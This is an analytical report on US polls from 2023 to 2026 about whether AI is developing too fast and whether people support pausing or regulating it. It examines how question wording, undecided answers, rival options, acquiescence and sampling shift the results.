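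On the supplement's question about pace, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% weren't sure. Since 71% supported regulation to slow AI down, at least 22% supported it without having said that AI was moving too fast. Some may have been unsure about the pace and preferred to be careful. Others may have agreed to a proposal that sounded sensible without connecting it to their earlier answer.

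The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announced its launch with a poll of 1,001 voters that YouGov conducted on 18–21 July 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* says that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. AI Impacts, which quotes the question's wording, also gives 72% for slowing down but 12% for speeding up. The press release has another inconsistency, giving both 83% and 86% as the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. Errors like these could not plausibly account for the lead of at least 60 points for slowing down.

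In the release, AIPI also tells politicians they have an incentive to support a slowdown, so its choice of questions deserves a close look. Voters who chose to slow down did not have to say by how much, or who should do it. When AIPI asked that year whether it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", fewer agreed (62%), and 26% disagreed. AIPI also conceded that voters cared less about AI than about other issues.

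### ChatGPT, the open letter or the news?

None of these questions about slowing AI had been asked before ChatGPT, so they can't show a change in opinion since before its release. The repeated questions can show one, and their dates help narrow down the cause.

| Survey and answer | Period | Change in points | Did the open letter fall within the period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Polling Institute: worried about a threat to human existence | April 2015 to January 2023 | +11 | No |
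| Dreksler and colleagues: "totally agree" on careful management | June 2018 to February 2023 | +19 | No |
| MITRE: today's AI is safe and secure | November 2022 to July 2023 | −9 | Yes |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | December 2022 to August 2023 | +14 | Yes |

Neither the open letter of March 2023 nor the release of GPT-4 can explain the first two changes, because the interviews ended before both. ChatGPT could explain them, but so could anything else that happened in the preceding years, such as crashes of self-driving cars or the spread of facial recognition. Pew found no increase in concern between late 2021 and December 2022, and MITRE found a decrease during roughly the same period. This counts against a steady rise in concern just before ChatGPT's launch, but existential worry may have grown between 2015 and 2021, when Monmouth didn't ask about it.

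The increases of 2023 are easier to connect with ChatGPT, though not with its release alone. Concern had not changed by mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release. It rose as ChatGPT spread, but in the same months OpenAI released GPT-4, the open letter appeared, and prominent researchers signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. None of the repeated questions was asked both shortly before and shortly after the letter, so nobody can say how much of Pew's 14-point increase the letter caused.

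In the Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to about 1,500 people in January and February 2022 and to a similar number in July and August 2023. Respondents judged whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, including who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and which prisoners to release. On average across the seven, the share who found AI making the decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who thought that only a human should decide, without any help from AI, rose from 18% to 26%.

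ChatGPT was not built to make any of these decisions, so people seem to have extended a new distrust to other kinds of AI. Fear of superintelligence is an unlikely explanation, because respondents were told to disregard "unrealistic" systems that surpass human intelligence. Swiss news coverage of AI roughly tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases made people more sceptical, though they say their study can't establish the cause. The study does show that the shift was not confined to the United States. Acceptance fell among people with less education but stayed fairly stable among university graduates.

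Personal experience of chatbots is a less convincing explanation than news coverage. In a July 2023 MITRE-Harris poll, 62% of American millennials and 57% of Gen Z said they were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of baby boomers. The younger generations were also the most willing to use AI for everyday tasks. Age groups differ in many other ways, but if using AI were what alarmed people, the generations most willing to use it would probably be the most concerned.

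Separating ChatGPT from the letter and the news is somewhat artificial. The letter was about the successors to GPT-4, and it would probably have received far less attention if ChatGPT had not already made AI a major news story. ChatGPT can reasonably be credited with starting this sequence of events, but not with each later effect on opinion.

If American support for a pause rose by as much as concern did in Pew's series, YouGov's 69% would have been about 55% before ChatGPT. If it rose by 19 points, as GovAI's "totally agree" answers did, it would have been 50%. These are rough guesses, because support for a policy need not rise in step with concern, and because YouGov's question cited a letter that did not exist in 2022. But a fairly even split or a modest majority is plausible, since 82% of the public already wanted AI regulated and 58% would have banned sentient AI.

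## Has American support for slowing AI grown since 2023?

The share of Americans who say AI is developing too fast has probably grown since 2023, by perhaps 6 to 12 points after adjusting for differences between the questionnaires. Support for a pause has not clearly grown. It was near 70% in two of the 2023 polls and about two-thirds in two polls from 2025. Neither conclusion is firm, because most of the polls come from different firms that worded their questions differently. A few firms repeated their own questions about harm, jobs and regulation, and found that Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026.

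### The pace question

In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey of mid-2023, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast. Most polls from 2026 found higher figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February. The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 71% in one poll that spring and 65% in a later one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% in a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

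Two polls of registered voters found lower figures. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll in which half said AI was moving too fast.

| Date | Pollster and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
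| June–July 2023 | AIMS; 1,099 adults | The pace of AI development | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow, 19% not sure |
| By early February 2026 | Fox News; registered voters | The use of AI in the United States | About 60% too quickly, 30% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew Research Center; 5,119 adults | Whether AI is "advancing" too quickly or too slowly | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
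| 9–11 May 2026 | The Economist/YouGov; 1,549 adult citizens | The pace of AI development | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | The Economist/YouGov; 1,604 adult citizens | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly |
| September 2026 | Poll reported by Gold; 1,502 registered voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | Half too fast |
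| 24–28 September 2026 | AP-NORC poll reported by Labow; 2,140 adults | The development of AI technology in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The table seems to show support rising by about 15 points over three years, but the gap between two pollsters is about as large. Their polls from September 2026 are 14 points apart, and opinion can't have moved that far within a month without some dramatic event.

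The lower September figure is hard to attribute to the poll's sample or sponsor. The poll surveyed registered voters rather than all adults, but Fox also surveyed registered voters and found a figure ten points higher. The sponsor, a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, had no obvious reason to want a low figure, since the AI industry had campaigned against him in his failed run for Congress.

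The starting point is just as uncertain. In March 2023 Public First asked Americans what should happen to the pace of AI development, and only 33% wanted it slower. Starting the series there would make the rise look twice as large. But that question was about policy, and people can be uncomfortable with the pace without wanting anyone to interfere.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, while 38% said about as fast as expected and 8% said slower. This result doesn't belong in the table because it measures expectations rather than support for slowing AI. Respondents could be surprised by the speed and pleased about it, or could have always expected AI to move fast and still object.

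### What "not sure" does to the trend

Pew and AP-NORC, which both used probability-based panels, found similar figures of 63% and 64%. The rest of the answers differ a good deal between the two polls, so the similar figures don't necessarily mean that opinion held steady between February and September 2026.

Pew listed "not sure" among the possible answers, and 16% of respondents chose it. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in that poll picked one of them. One way to compare the polls is to leave out the undecided:

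share among those who chose = too fast / (too fast + about right + too slow)

Excluding undecided respondents raises Pew's figure from 63% to 75% (63 / (63 + 19 + 2)) and AP-NORC's from 64% to 65% (64 / (64 + 27 + 8)). The gap between the two polls grows from one point to ten, and the later poll, AP-NORC, is now lower. AIMS also had many undecided respondents, and its figure rises from 49% to 60%.

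Sampling error can't account for a gap of ten points. The margin for the difference between two polls is smaller than the sum of their separate margins, because the two errors will partly cancel out as often as they add up:

margin for the difference = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Pew's margin of error is 1.6 points and AP-NORC's is 2.9, so the margin for the difference is √(1.6² + 2.9²), or about 3.3 points. The original one-point gap is well within that margin. Leaving out the undecided makes Pew's sample smaller, but the resulting shares are further from 50%, which reduces sampling error. The margin for the new comparison is about 3.2 points.

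Taken at face value, the recalculated figures would mean that "too fast" rose from 60% in 2023 to 75% in February 2026, then fell to 65% by September. A fall would be odd in a year when leaders of the AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, as *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) points out. The apparent fall is more likely a result of the recalculation, which excludes people who weren't sure and so assumes that they would have split in the same way as everyone else. These people may be more inclined to choose "about right" when a pollster doesn't let them say they're unsure.

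The two YouGov polls come close to testing this. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 2% "too slow", which leaves nobody undecided. Three weeks later YouGov (2026) asked what it calls a "similar question" and got 65%, 22% and 1%. The other 12% gave none of these answers, presumably because the second question let them say they weren't sure. If opinion didn't change in those three weeks, about half of the 12% would have said "too fast" when pressed, and most of the others would have said "about right".

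This estimate is rough because each YouGov poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, which makes the margin for the six-point drop nearly five, and because the wording changed slightly. It is still better evidence about undecided people than an assumption. The last column of the next table uses this estimate to add half of the undecided to "too fast".

| Poll | "Too fast" among all | Undecided | "Too fast" among those who chose | "Too fast" plus half of the undecided |
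|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, mid-2023 | 49% | 19% | 60% | 59% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 16% | 75% | 71% |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| YouGov, late May 2026 | 65% | 12% | 74% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 1% | 65% | 65% |

The adjustment was chosen to make the two YouGov figures in the last column match, but Pew's figure is also 71%, which the adjustment did not guarantee. On this basis, the share answering "too fast" has risen since 2023 by about 12 points according to Pew and YouGov, and by about 6 according to AP-NORC. The margin of error for comparing AIMS with AP-NORC is about 4 points, so even the smaller rise is probably not due to sampling error alone, though a house effect of a few points could still produce it.

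AP-NORC's result remains lower than Pew's even after the adjustment, possibly because its question named the United States. AP-NORC and Fox asked about AI in the United States, and 8% and 6% of their respondents, respectively, said it was moving too slowly. Pew and YouGov named no country, and only 1% or 2% of their respondents said so. Mentioning the United States may remind some people of competition with China. If so, Pew's wording is closer to that of AIMS, and the larger estimate of the rise is the better one. Only a split-sample experiment could settle whether the wording has this effect.

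### The pause question

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, affects most pause questions more than it affects the pace question, where "too fast" and "too slow" are equally easy to choose. Pause questions also vary more in what they propose.

Two polls from 2025 can be compared with the 2023 results. The polling company Verasight ran one on its own account, and its report, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, puts support at 67%. The public relations firm Bryson Gillette ran the other, which the Future of Life Institute published. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts support for an immediate pause at "just under two-thirds".

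| Date | Pollster and sample | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov; 20,810 adults | A six-month pause, after a sentence saying that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for one | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| 2023 | YouGov, another question | A six-month pause | 58% support, 23% oppose |
| 2023 | Rethink Priorities | A pause on AI research, after arguments on both sides | 51% support, 25% oppose |
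| June–July 2023 | AIMS; 1,099 adults | A six-month pause on AI development | 69% support |
| 18–21 July 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov; 1,001 voters | A "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% support, 25% oppose |
| 30 July–4 August 2025 | Verasight; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% support, 16% oppose |
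| 29 September–5 October 2025 | Bryson Gillette; 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on development until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |

The 2023 results range from 49% to 69%, with two at 69%, so whether support has grown depends on which of them can fairly be compared with the 67% found in August 2025. Support had fallen by 2 points if the fair comparison is 69%, but risen by 18 if it is 49%.

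YouGov's question of April 2023 is the closest match to Verasight's. Both told respondents that people with relevant knowledge had proposed the pause, neither gave an argument against it, and both let people say they weren't sure. The answers are remarkably similar:

| Answer | YouGov, April 2023 | Verasight, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 41% | 36% |
| Moderate support | 28% | 31% |
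| Opposed | 13% | 16% |
| Not sure | 18% | 17% |

The two-point fall in total support is within the margin of error for the difference, which is a little over 3 points, but the five-point fall in strong support exceeds it. Enthusiasm may not have faded, though, because the polls proposed different pauses, and some of the differences would tend to lower support while others would raise it. YouGov's pause would have ended after six months, while Verasight's would last until new regulations arrived, which could take years, so some people would support only YouGov's. But Verasight's pause covered only systems more capable than most people at most tasks, so a respondent could expect today's products to stay available.

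The two polls also introduced their questions differently. YouGov quoted the open letter's warning only days after the letter had made the news, while Verasight said only that "some experts" had proposed a pause. Verasight found almost the same support for a longer pause despite its weaker introduction, so underlying support may have grown. The result could also mean that about two-thirds of Americans will approve of almost any pause that experts are said to favour.

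The Future of Life Institute promoted the Bryson Gillette survey's finding that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI (the survey's term for superintelligence) should never be developed, or should be developed only after somebody confirms that it can be controlled and made safe. This includes 30% who chose "never". The 64% figure does not measure support for a pause, which was the subject of a separate question about development now.

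Respondents in that survey could give a neutral answer, so support of nearly two-thirds is somewhat stronger evidence than the same figure from Verasight would be. But the survey also asked people to rate lists of benefits and risks, and the risks included human extinction and uncontrollable AI. If those lists came before the pause question, they gave respondents reasons to support a pause that they might not otherwise have considered.

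The share of Americans who say AI is moving "too fast" has probably risen, but the polls don't establish that support for a pause stayed level. That claim relies on one near-match between two polls, and no two polls in the table use the same wording.

If both halves are right, a plausible explanation is that some people agreed to a pause in 2023 because it sounded prudent, and came to believe only later that AI was moving too fast. In 2023 many AIMS respondents supported restraint without saying that the pace was a problem. By 2026 the share who thought AI was moving too fast had risen almost to the share who would pause it.

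### Slower, but not stopped

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful about scientific advances, though pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

The Bryson Gillette survey found a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, more than supported the immediate pause. For AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, 40% wanted development to wait for proof of safety and control. Only 17% wanted such AI never to be developed, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI.

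More than a third of respondents must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, by the calculation used earlier for overlapping majorities. The two proposals conflict if taken literally, but the survey asked about each separately, and these respondents may have meant that they would accept either one in place of the present speed. If two-thirds of respondents support a pause in a poll, that therefore doesn't show that two-thirds prefer it to a slowdown.

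In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, a priority that might make people hesitate to stop AI.

Support for slowing AI is highest when pollsters ask people to choose between care and speed, but these polls show no growth since 2023. In July 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 82% favoured going "slowly and deliberately". Nearly two years later, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if that meant mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach,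 while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

The three questions were worded differently, so small differences between their results mean little. The Axios question paired speed with mistakes, which made the slow option especially attractive. Balara's question gave people a reason to want speed, and they still preferred the slower option by about four to one. Americans already overwhelmingly preferred care in 2023, which left little room for growth except in support for stronger measures.

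### The same questions, repeated

Polls that repeat a question avoid most of these difficulties. The ones below measure attitudes that could lead someone to want a slowdown, though they don't ask about slowing AI itself. Quinnipiac University telephoned random samples of Americans in April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey that Gallup and Bentley University have run every year since 2023. Pew's question about concern and excitement is included for comparison.

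| Pollster and answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | Not asked | 44% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University: AI will reduce job opportunities | Not asked | 56% | 70% |
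| Quinnipiac University: the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Not asked | 69% | 74% |

Quinnipiac found the largest changes. Its 2026 poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if the 2025 poll was similar, the margin for a difference between them is about 4.7. The increases on daily life and jobs are far larger than that. Part of the 11-point increase on daily life came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm than good rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

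In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, then rose by 8 in a single year. That rise brought the share almost back to its 2023 level, though it would look like a new high in data from only the last two years. Quinnipiac's series starts in 2025, so its increase may also be partly a recovery from a low point. Pew found no such dip, perhaps because people can stay concerned about AI while becoming more hopeful about its results.

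On expectations about jobs, by contrast, Gallup's figure of 79% is higher than in any of its earlier surveys, and Quinnipiac found an even steeper rise. Gallup also found that the share of people who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, though it was still a little higher than in 2023 or 2024.

Gallup's overall figure was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, but younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share seeing more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. Because this group is roughly a fifth of American adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about five points to offset the rise.

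Of these questions, Quinnipiac's on regulation comes closest to measuring support for restraint. The share wanting more regulation rose from 69% to 74%, an increase close to the margin of error for the difference. Among people with an opinion, it rose less, from 82% to 85%. So the desire for more regulation grew slightly at most, in a year when expectations about jobs and daily life worsened sharply. People have also lost some confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67% had little or none, up from 62% in August 2024.

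Hearing more about AI doesn't seem to have made more Americans concerned about it. In Pew's surveys, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 33% in August 2023 to 47% in June 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited barely changed.

But Pew's question measures how many people are concerned, not how strongly they feel. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans say they are worried about AI, and that the share who say they are angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Someone who was mildly concerned in 2023 and is angry now could have given Pew the same answer both times.

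## How much do question wording and sampling change the result?

Adding arguments to a pause question made little difference in the one experiment that tested this. The alternative offered matters much more. In a June 2026 poll, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI when the other option was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the other option was mandatory safety standards. The choice of online panel can also change a result by about nine points, as much as the whole estimated rise in "too fast" answers since 2023.

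### Arguments for and against a pause

After its poll of 3 April 2023 found 69% support for a six-month pause, YouGov tested whether the wording had produced that figure. Between 7 and 11 April, it randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions of the question. The plain version had no introduction. The original version cited the fears of the technology leaders who had signed the open letter. The balanced version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened highly beneficial research.

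Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked a similar question of 2,444 adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The question's introduction mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders" instead of unnamed critics. Respondents could also choose a neutral answer.

| Poll in April 2023 | Introduction | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
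|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' view | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' and critics' views | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 3 April | Supporters' view | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Rethink Priorities | Supporters' and opponents' views | 51% | 25% | 67% |

(For the plain version, AI Impacts lists 58% and 23%, a point higher than YouGov's article.)

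YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested". But each version went to only about 333 people, so the margin of error for a difference between two versions is about 7 points. YouGov could have missed a five-point shift in support caused by the introductions.

The gap between YouGov's two polls is harder to explain. With identical wording, support was 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later, and chance would rarely produce an 8-point difference with samples of these sizes. YouGov points out that the earlier poll came shortly after the letter. But the Sentience Institute asked the same question in its AIMS survey that summer, months after the letter, and also found 69% support.

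The questions asked beforehand may have mattered more. In the 3 April poll, respondents had just said how likely they thought AI was to overtake human intelligence. Respondents to the later poll had rated nine possible causes of human extinction, and AI came fifth, well behind nuclear weapons. Thinking about nuclear war may have made AI seem less urgent. The AIMS questionnaire, by contrast, dealt mainly with AI's risks and safety. The later YouGov poll also left out non-citizens, but they make up fewer than one in ten American adults. Even unanimous support among them would have raised overall support by less than four points.

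Rethink Priorities attributes its lower support figure to its more neutral wording. The 20% who chose the neutral answer can't explain the whole difference, because opposition was also higher than in any of YouGov's versions. The Prolific sample may also have contributed.

Differences in wording and answer options seem to matter more for general attitudes to AI. In January 2023, 9% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, and 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made respondents think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities let people choose between degrees of good and harm, and 19% expected an even balance, compared with 46% in Monmouth's poll.

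The two pollsters also asked about a federal agency for AI modelled on the US drug regulator. They used nearly the same wording, yet Monmouth found 55% in favour and Rethink Priorities 70%. So the Rethink Priorities survey found higher support for a regulator, even though its figure for a pause was lower.

### The rival option

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Three of the questions paired these approaches to regulation with each other:

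- No regulation, with users responsible for any illegal activity and no extra rules for the companies that make the models.
- Mandatory standards, which would require companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models.
- A ban on building AI more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

AIPI calls the third option a ban, but it is a pause because it would end once a condition was met. The poll offered similar choices about data centres in the respondent's community.

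| Proposal | Rival option | Chose the proposal | Chose the rival | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Ban on new local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban on new local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

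Mandatory standards also beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Together, the results rank standards first, the temporary ban second and no regulation last. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21), or two-thirds of those who backed the ban in the first pairing, chose it over no regulation but not over standards. In another AI Policy Institute poll, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, respondents chose among four approaches, from pausing AI altogether to leaving companies free. Mandatory standards drew 80%, which leaves at most 20% for a pause.

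These pairings test which of two policies people prefer, not whether they would accept the other. A voter who prefers standards might still be content with a pause, so neither 21% nor 63% is the total support for a pause. They also don't measure how strongly people feel.

These three questions also leave out objections to the policies, such as that a ban might delay new medicines or that standards might fail. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's own report on the poll, says that most of the policy questions paired each option "against its strongest objection", but these three did not.

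The choice between standards and a ban depends greatly on whether the standards might fail. As described, the standards would give models guardrails against extreme risks, including "evading human control". Anyone who accepted this description had little reason to want a ban as well. But AIPI's report, which summarises arguments for and against regulating AI, includes the argument that keeping advanced AI under human control is still an unsolved problem. If respondents had heard this argument, more of them might have chosen to wait.

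The order of the questions may also have raised support for standards. AIPI says it used split-sample experiments for some topics, but its published results show no separate groups for these pairings, so all respondents seem to have chosen first between standards and no regulation. Two questions later, they chose between standards and a ban, and some who had just endorsed standards may have repeated that answer to be consistent.

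Support for the local data-centre ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, less than half the fall in support for the ban on more powerful AI. The safeguards covered safety, security, transparency and help for workers, but not noise, water or electricity bills. The 38% who still wanted no data centre may have had local objections that rules for AI models could not address. Opposition to a nearby data centre is therefore a poor measure of how many people want AI development slowed.

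A milder measure can also be less popular than a stricter one. In the same poll, 71% supported a bill to make companies test powerful models before release, while 59% supported the existing arrangement in which companies let government experts test them. Both questions included arguments for and against. In the second, critics argued that government could gain too much influence over private companies, which may have worried people more than the testing itself.

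### Agreeing with statements

AIPI also asked the same voters to agree or disagree with three statements. The results were much higher than for any of the pairings:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed | 84% | 7% |
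| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% | 8% |

Acquiescence probably raised all three figures, since some people agree with a statement out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of a reason to disagree. AIPI did not ask anyone whether they agreed with the opposite statements, so the poll can't show how large the effect was.

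The 2023 AIMS survey can be used to estimate the effect of wording because it included two versions of one statement, which differed only in using "support" or "oppose" (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71% agreed with supporting regulation that slows AI and 37% agreed with opposing it, so at least 8% agreed with both. Some of these people may have missed the word "oppose".

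Subtracting 8 points from each figure leaves 63% for slowing AI by regulation and 29% against. The lead is still 34 points, because people who agree with everything add equally to both sides. In AIPI's poll, subtracting 8 points would lower support for waiting until AI is controllable from 82% to 74%, still far above the 8% who disagreed. Acquiescence inflates support on such questions but can't have created these majorities.

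A larger problem with AIPI's statements is that almost nobody would want to defend the opposite. To reject the third, a voter had to be willing to let companies build superhuman AI they could not control. The statement also did not specify who would judge whether a company had shown control, or whether the rule would be legally binding. Agreement is better evidence that people care about control than that they would back a particular pause.

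Another reason some AIMS figures are high is that the percentages for agreement leave out everyone with no opinion (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). The 71% for regulation and the 63% for banning smarter-than-human AI are shares of people who had a view, while the 69% for a six-month pause is a share of all respondents. If one in ten had no opinion about the ban, for example, support among all respondents would be 57%, and the gap between the pause and the ban would double from 6 points to 12.

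### Questions that name a cost

A survey question can make agreement less automatic by telling people what they would give up. The 2025 Axios Harris poll did this for both answers. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a similar question from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on American competitiveness in technology. The table compares these questions with three others.

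| Pollster | More cautious choice | Less cautious choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | Develop AI slowly and get it right, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop it quickly, even if that means mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Manage the risks with a careful approach | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
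| Ipsos, 2023 | "Unchecked development of AI" is the bigger risk | Regulation that slows AI development is the bigger risk | 75% to 21% |
| Data for Progress, 2023 | Agree with a message in favour of slowing AI | Agree with a message against slowing AI | 56% to 35% |

Caution was the more popular choice every time, including in the Fox poll, which drew a random sample from a national list of voters and used telephone interviewers for about three-quarters of its 1,001 interviews. The result is therefore not limited to opt-in panels. But some of the alternatives were easy to reject. Few people would choose "mistakes" or "unchecked development", and delayed breakthroughs are an abstract loss. A harder test of support for caution would be to ask people to choose between a two-year delay in cancer treatments and a small risk of disaster.

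The Data for Progress question, which included a message from each side, produced the narrowest lead in the table. AIPI's 2023 polling shows a similar but smaller effect. In both versions of its speed question, 72% wanted to slow down, but the share wanting to speed up was 15% in the more detailed version and 8% in the other. The added detail seems to have led undecided people to choose speeding up without turning others against slowing down.

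A conjoint experiment states the trade-off less bluntly. Researchers build policy proposals from randomly chosen features, ask people to choose between two at a time, and work out how much each feature helps a proposal win. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal promoted either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

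Proposals for safety won more often than proposals for innovation by 12 points, or roughly 56% to 44%. That is a much smaller lead than in the direct questions, but part of the difference is arithmetic. If the software chose each proposal's aim independently, both proposals had the same aim in about half of the pairs, and safety could not gain an advantage there. The 56% would then be an average of 50% in those pairs and a share *p* in the pairs where safety met innovation:

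0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × *p* = 56%, so *p* = 62%

The 62% for safety is still well below the 77% or 80% in the direct questions. The preference for safety was stronger in the US than in most of the other countries, so the American figure should be somewhat higher. But the experiment also offered innovation without linking it to mistakes or missing rules, and more people chose it when it was presented that way.

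People can still support regulation after hearing the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults about proposals before Congress. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties then favoured all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

### The China argument

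Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would let China overtake the United States. Many Americans care about U.S. leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of this leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% called U.S. leadership in AI not too important or not at all important.

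Neither question asked people to give up anything for that leadership. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on Change Research polls that asked about both goals. In March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI. When the firm asked 2,702 voters to choose between them in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose that lead, though the article gives no percentages.

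AIPI's June 2026 poll shows how much support for American leadership in AI depends on the alternative offered. Asked to choose a priority for AI policy, 71% of voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving its strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In another question, 69% wanted the government to focus on reviewing advanced models for safety, and 19% wanted it to help companies develop AI quickly. Opponents of regulation could cite the first result and supporters the second, although at least 40% of voters chose both strategic advantage and safety review.

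These polls don't show whether the argument about competition with China changes people's minds about limiting AI, because none of them compared people who had heard it with people who had not. America's New Majority Project, which polls for a political audience, asked the same people about AI policy twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. The poll then asked them whether China's Communist Party becoming the leader in AI would be the greater danger, and whether they trusted the party to keep to an international agreement. Afterwards, 50% supported limits and 33% supported developing AI as quickly as possible.

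The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17, the largest effect of any argument in these polls. But repeating a question after a series of pointed ones suggests to respondents that they should reconsider, and some will change their answer to oblige. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change the argument itself caused. Half of respondents still wanted limits, even though they heard no reply to the argument, such as the case for an agreement that inspectors could verify.

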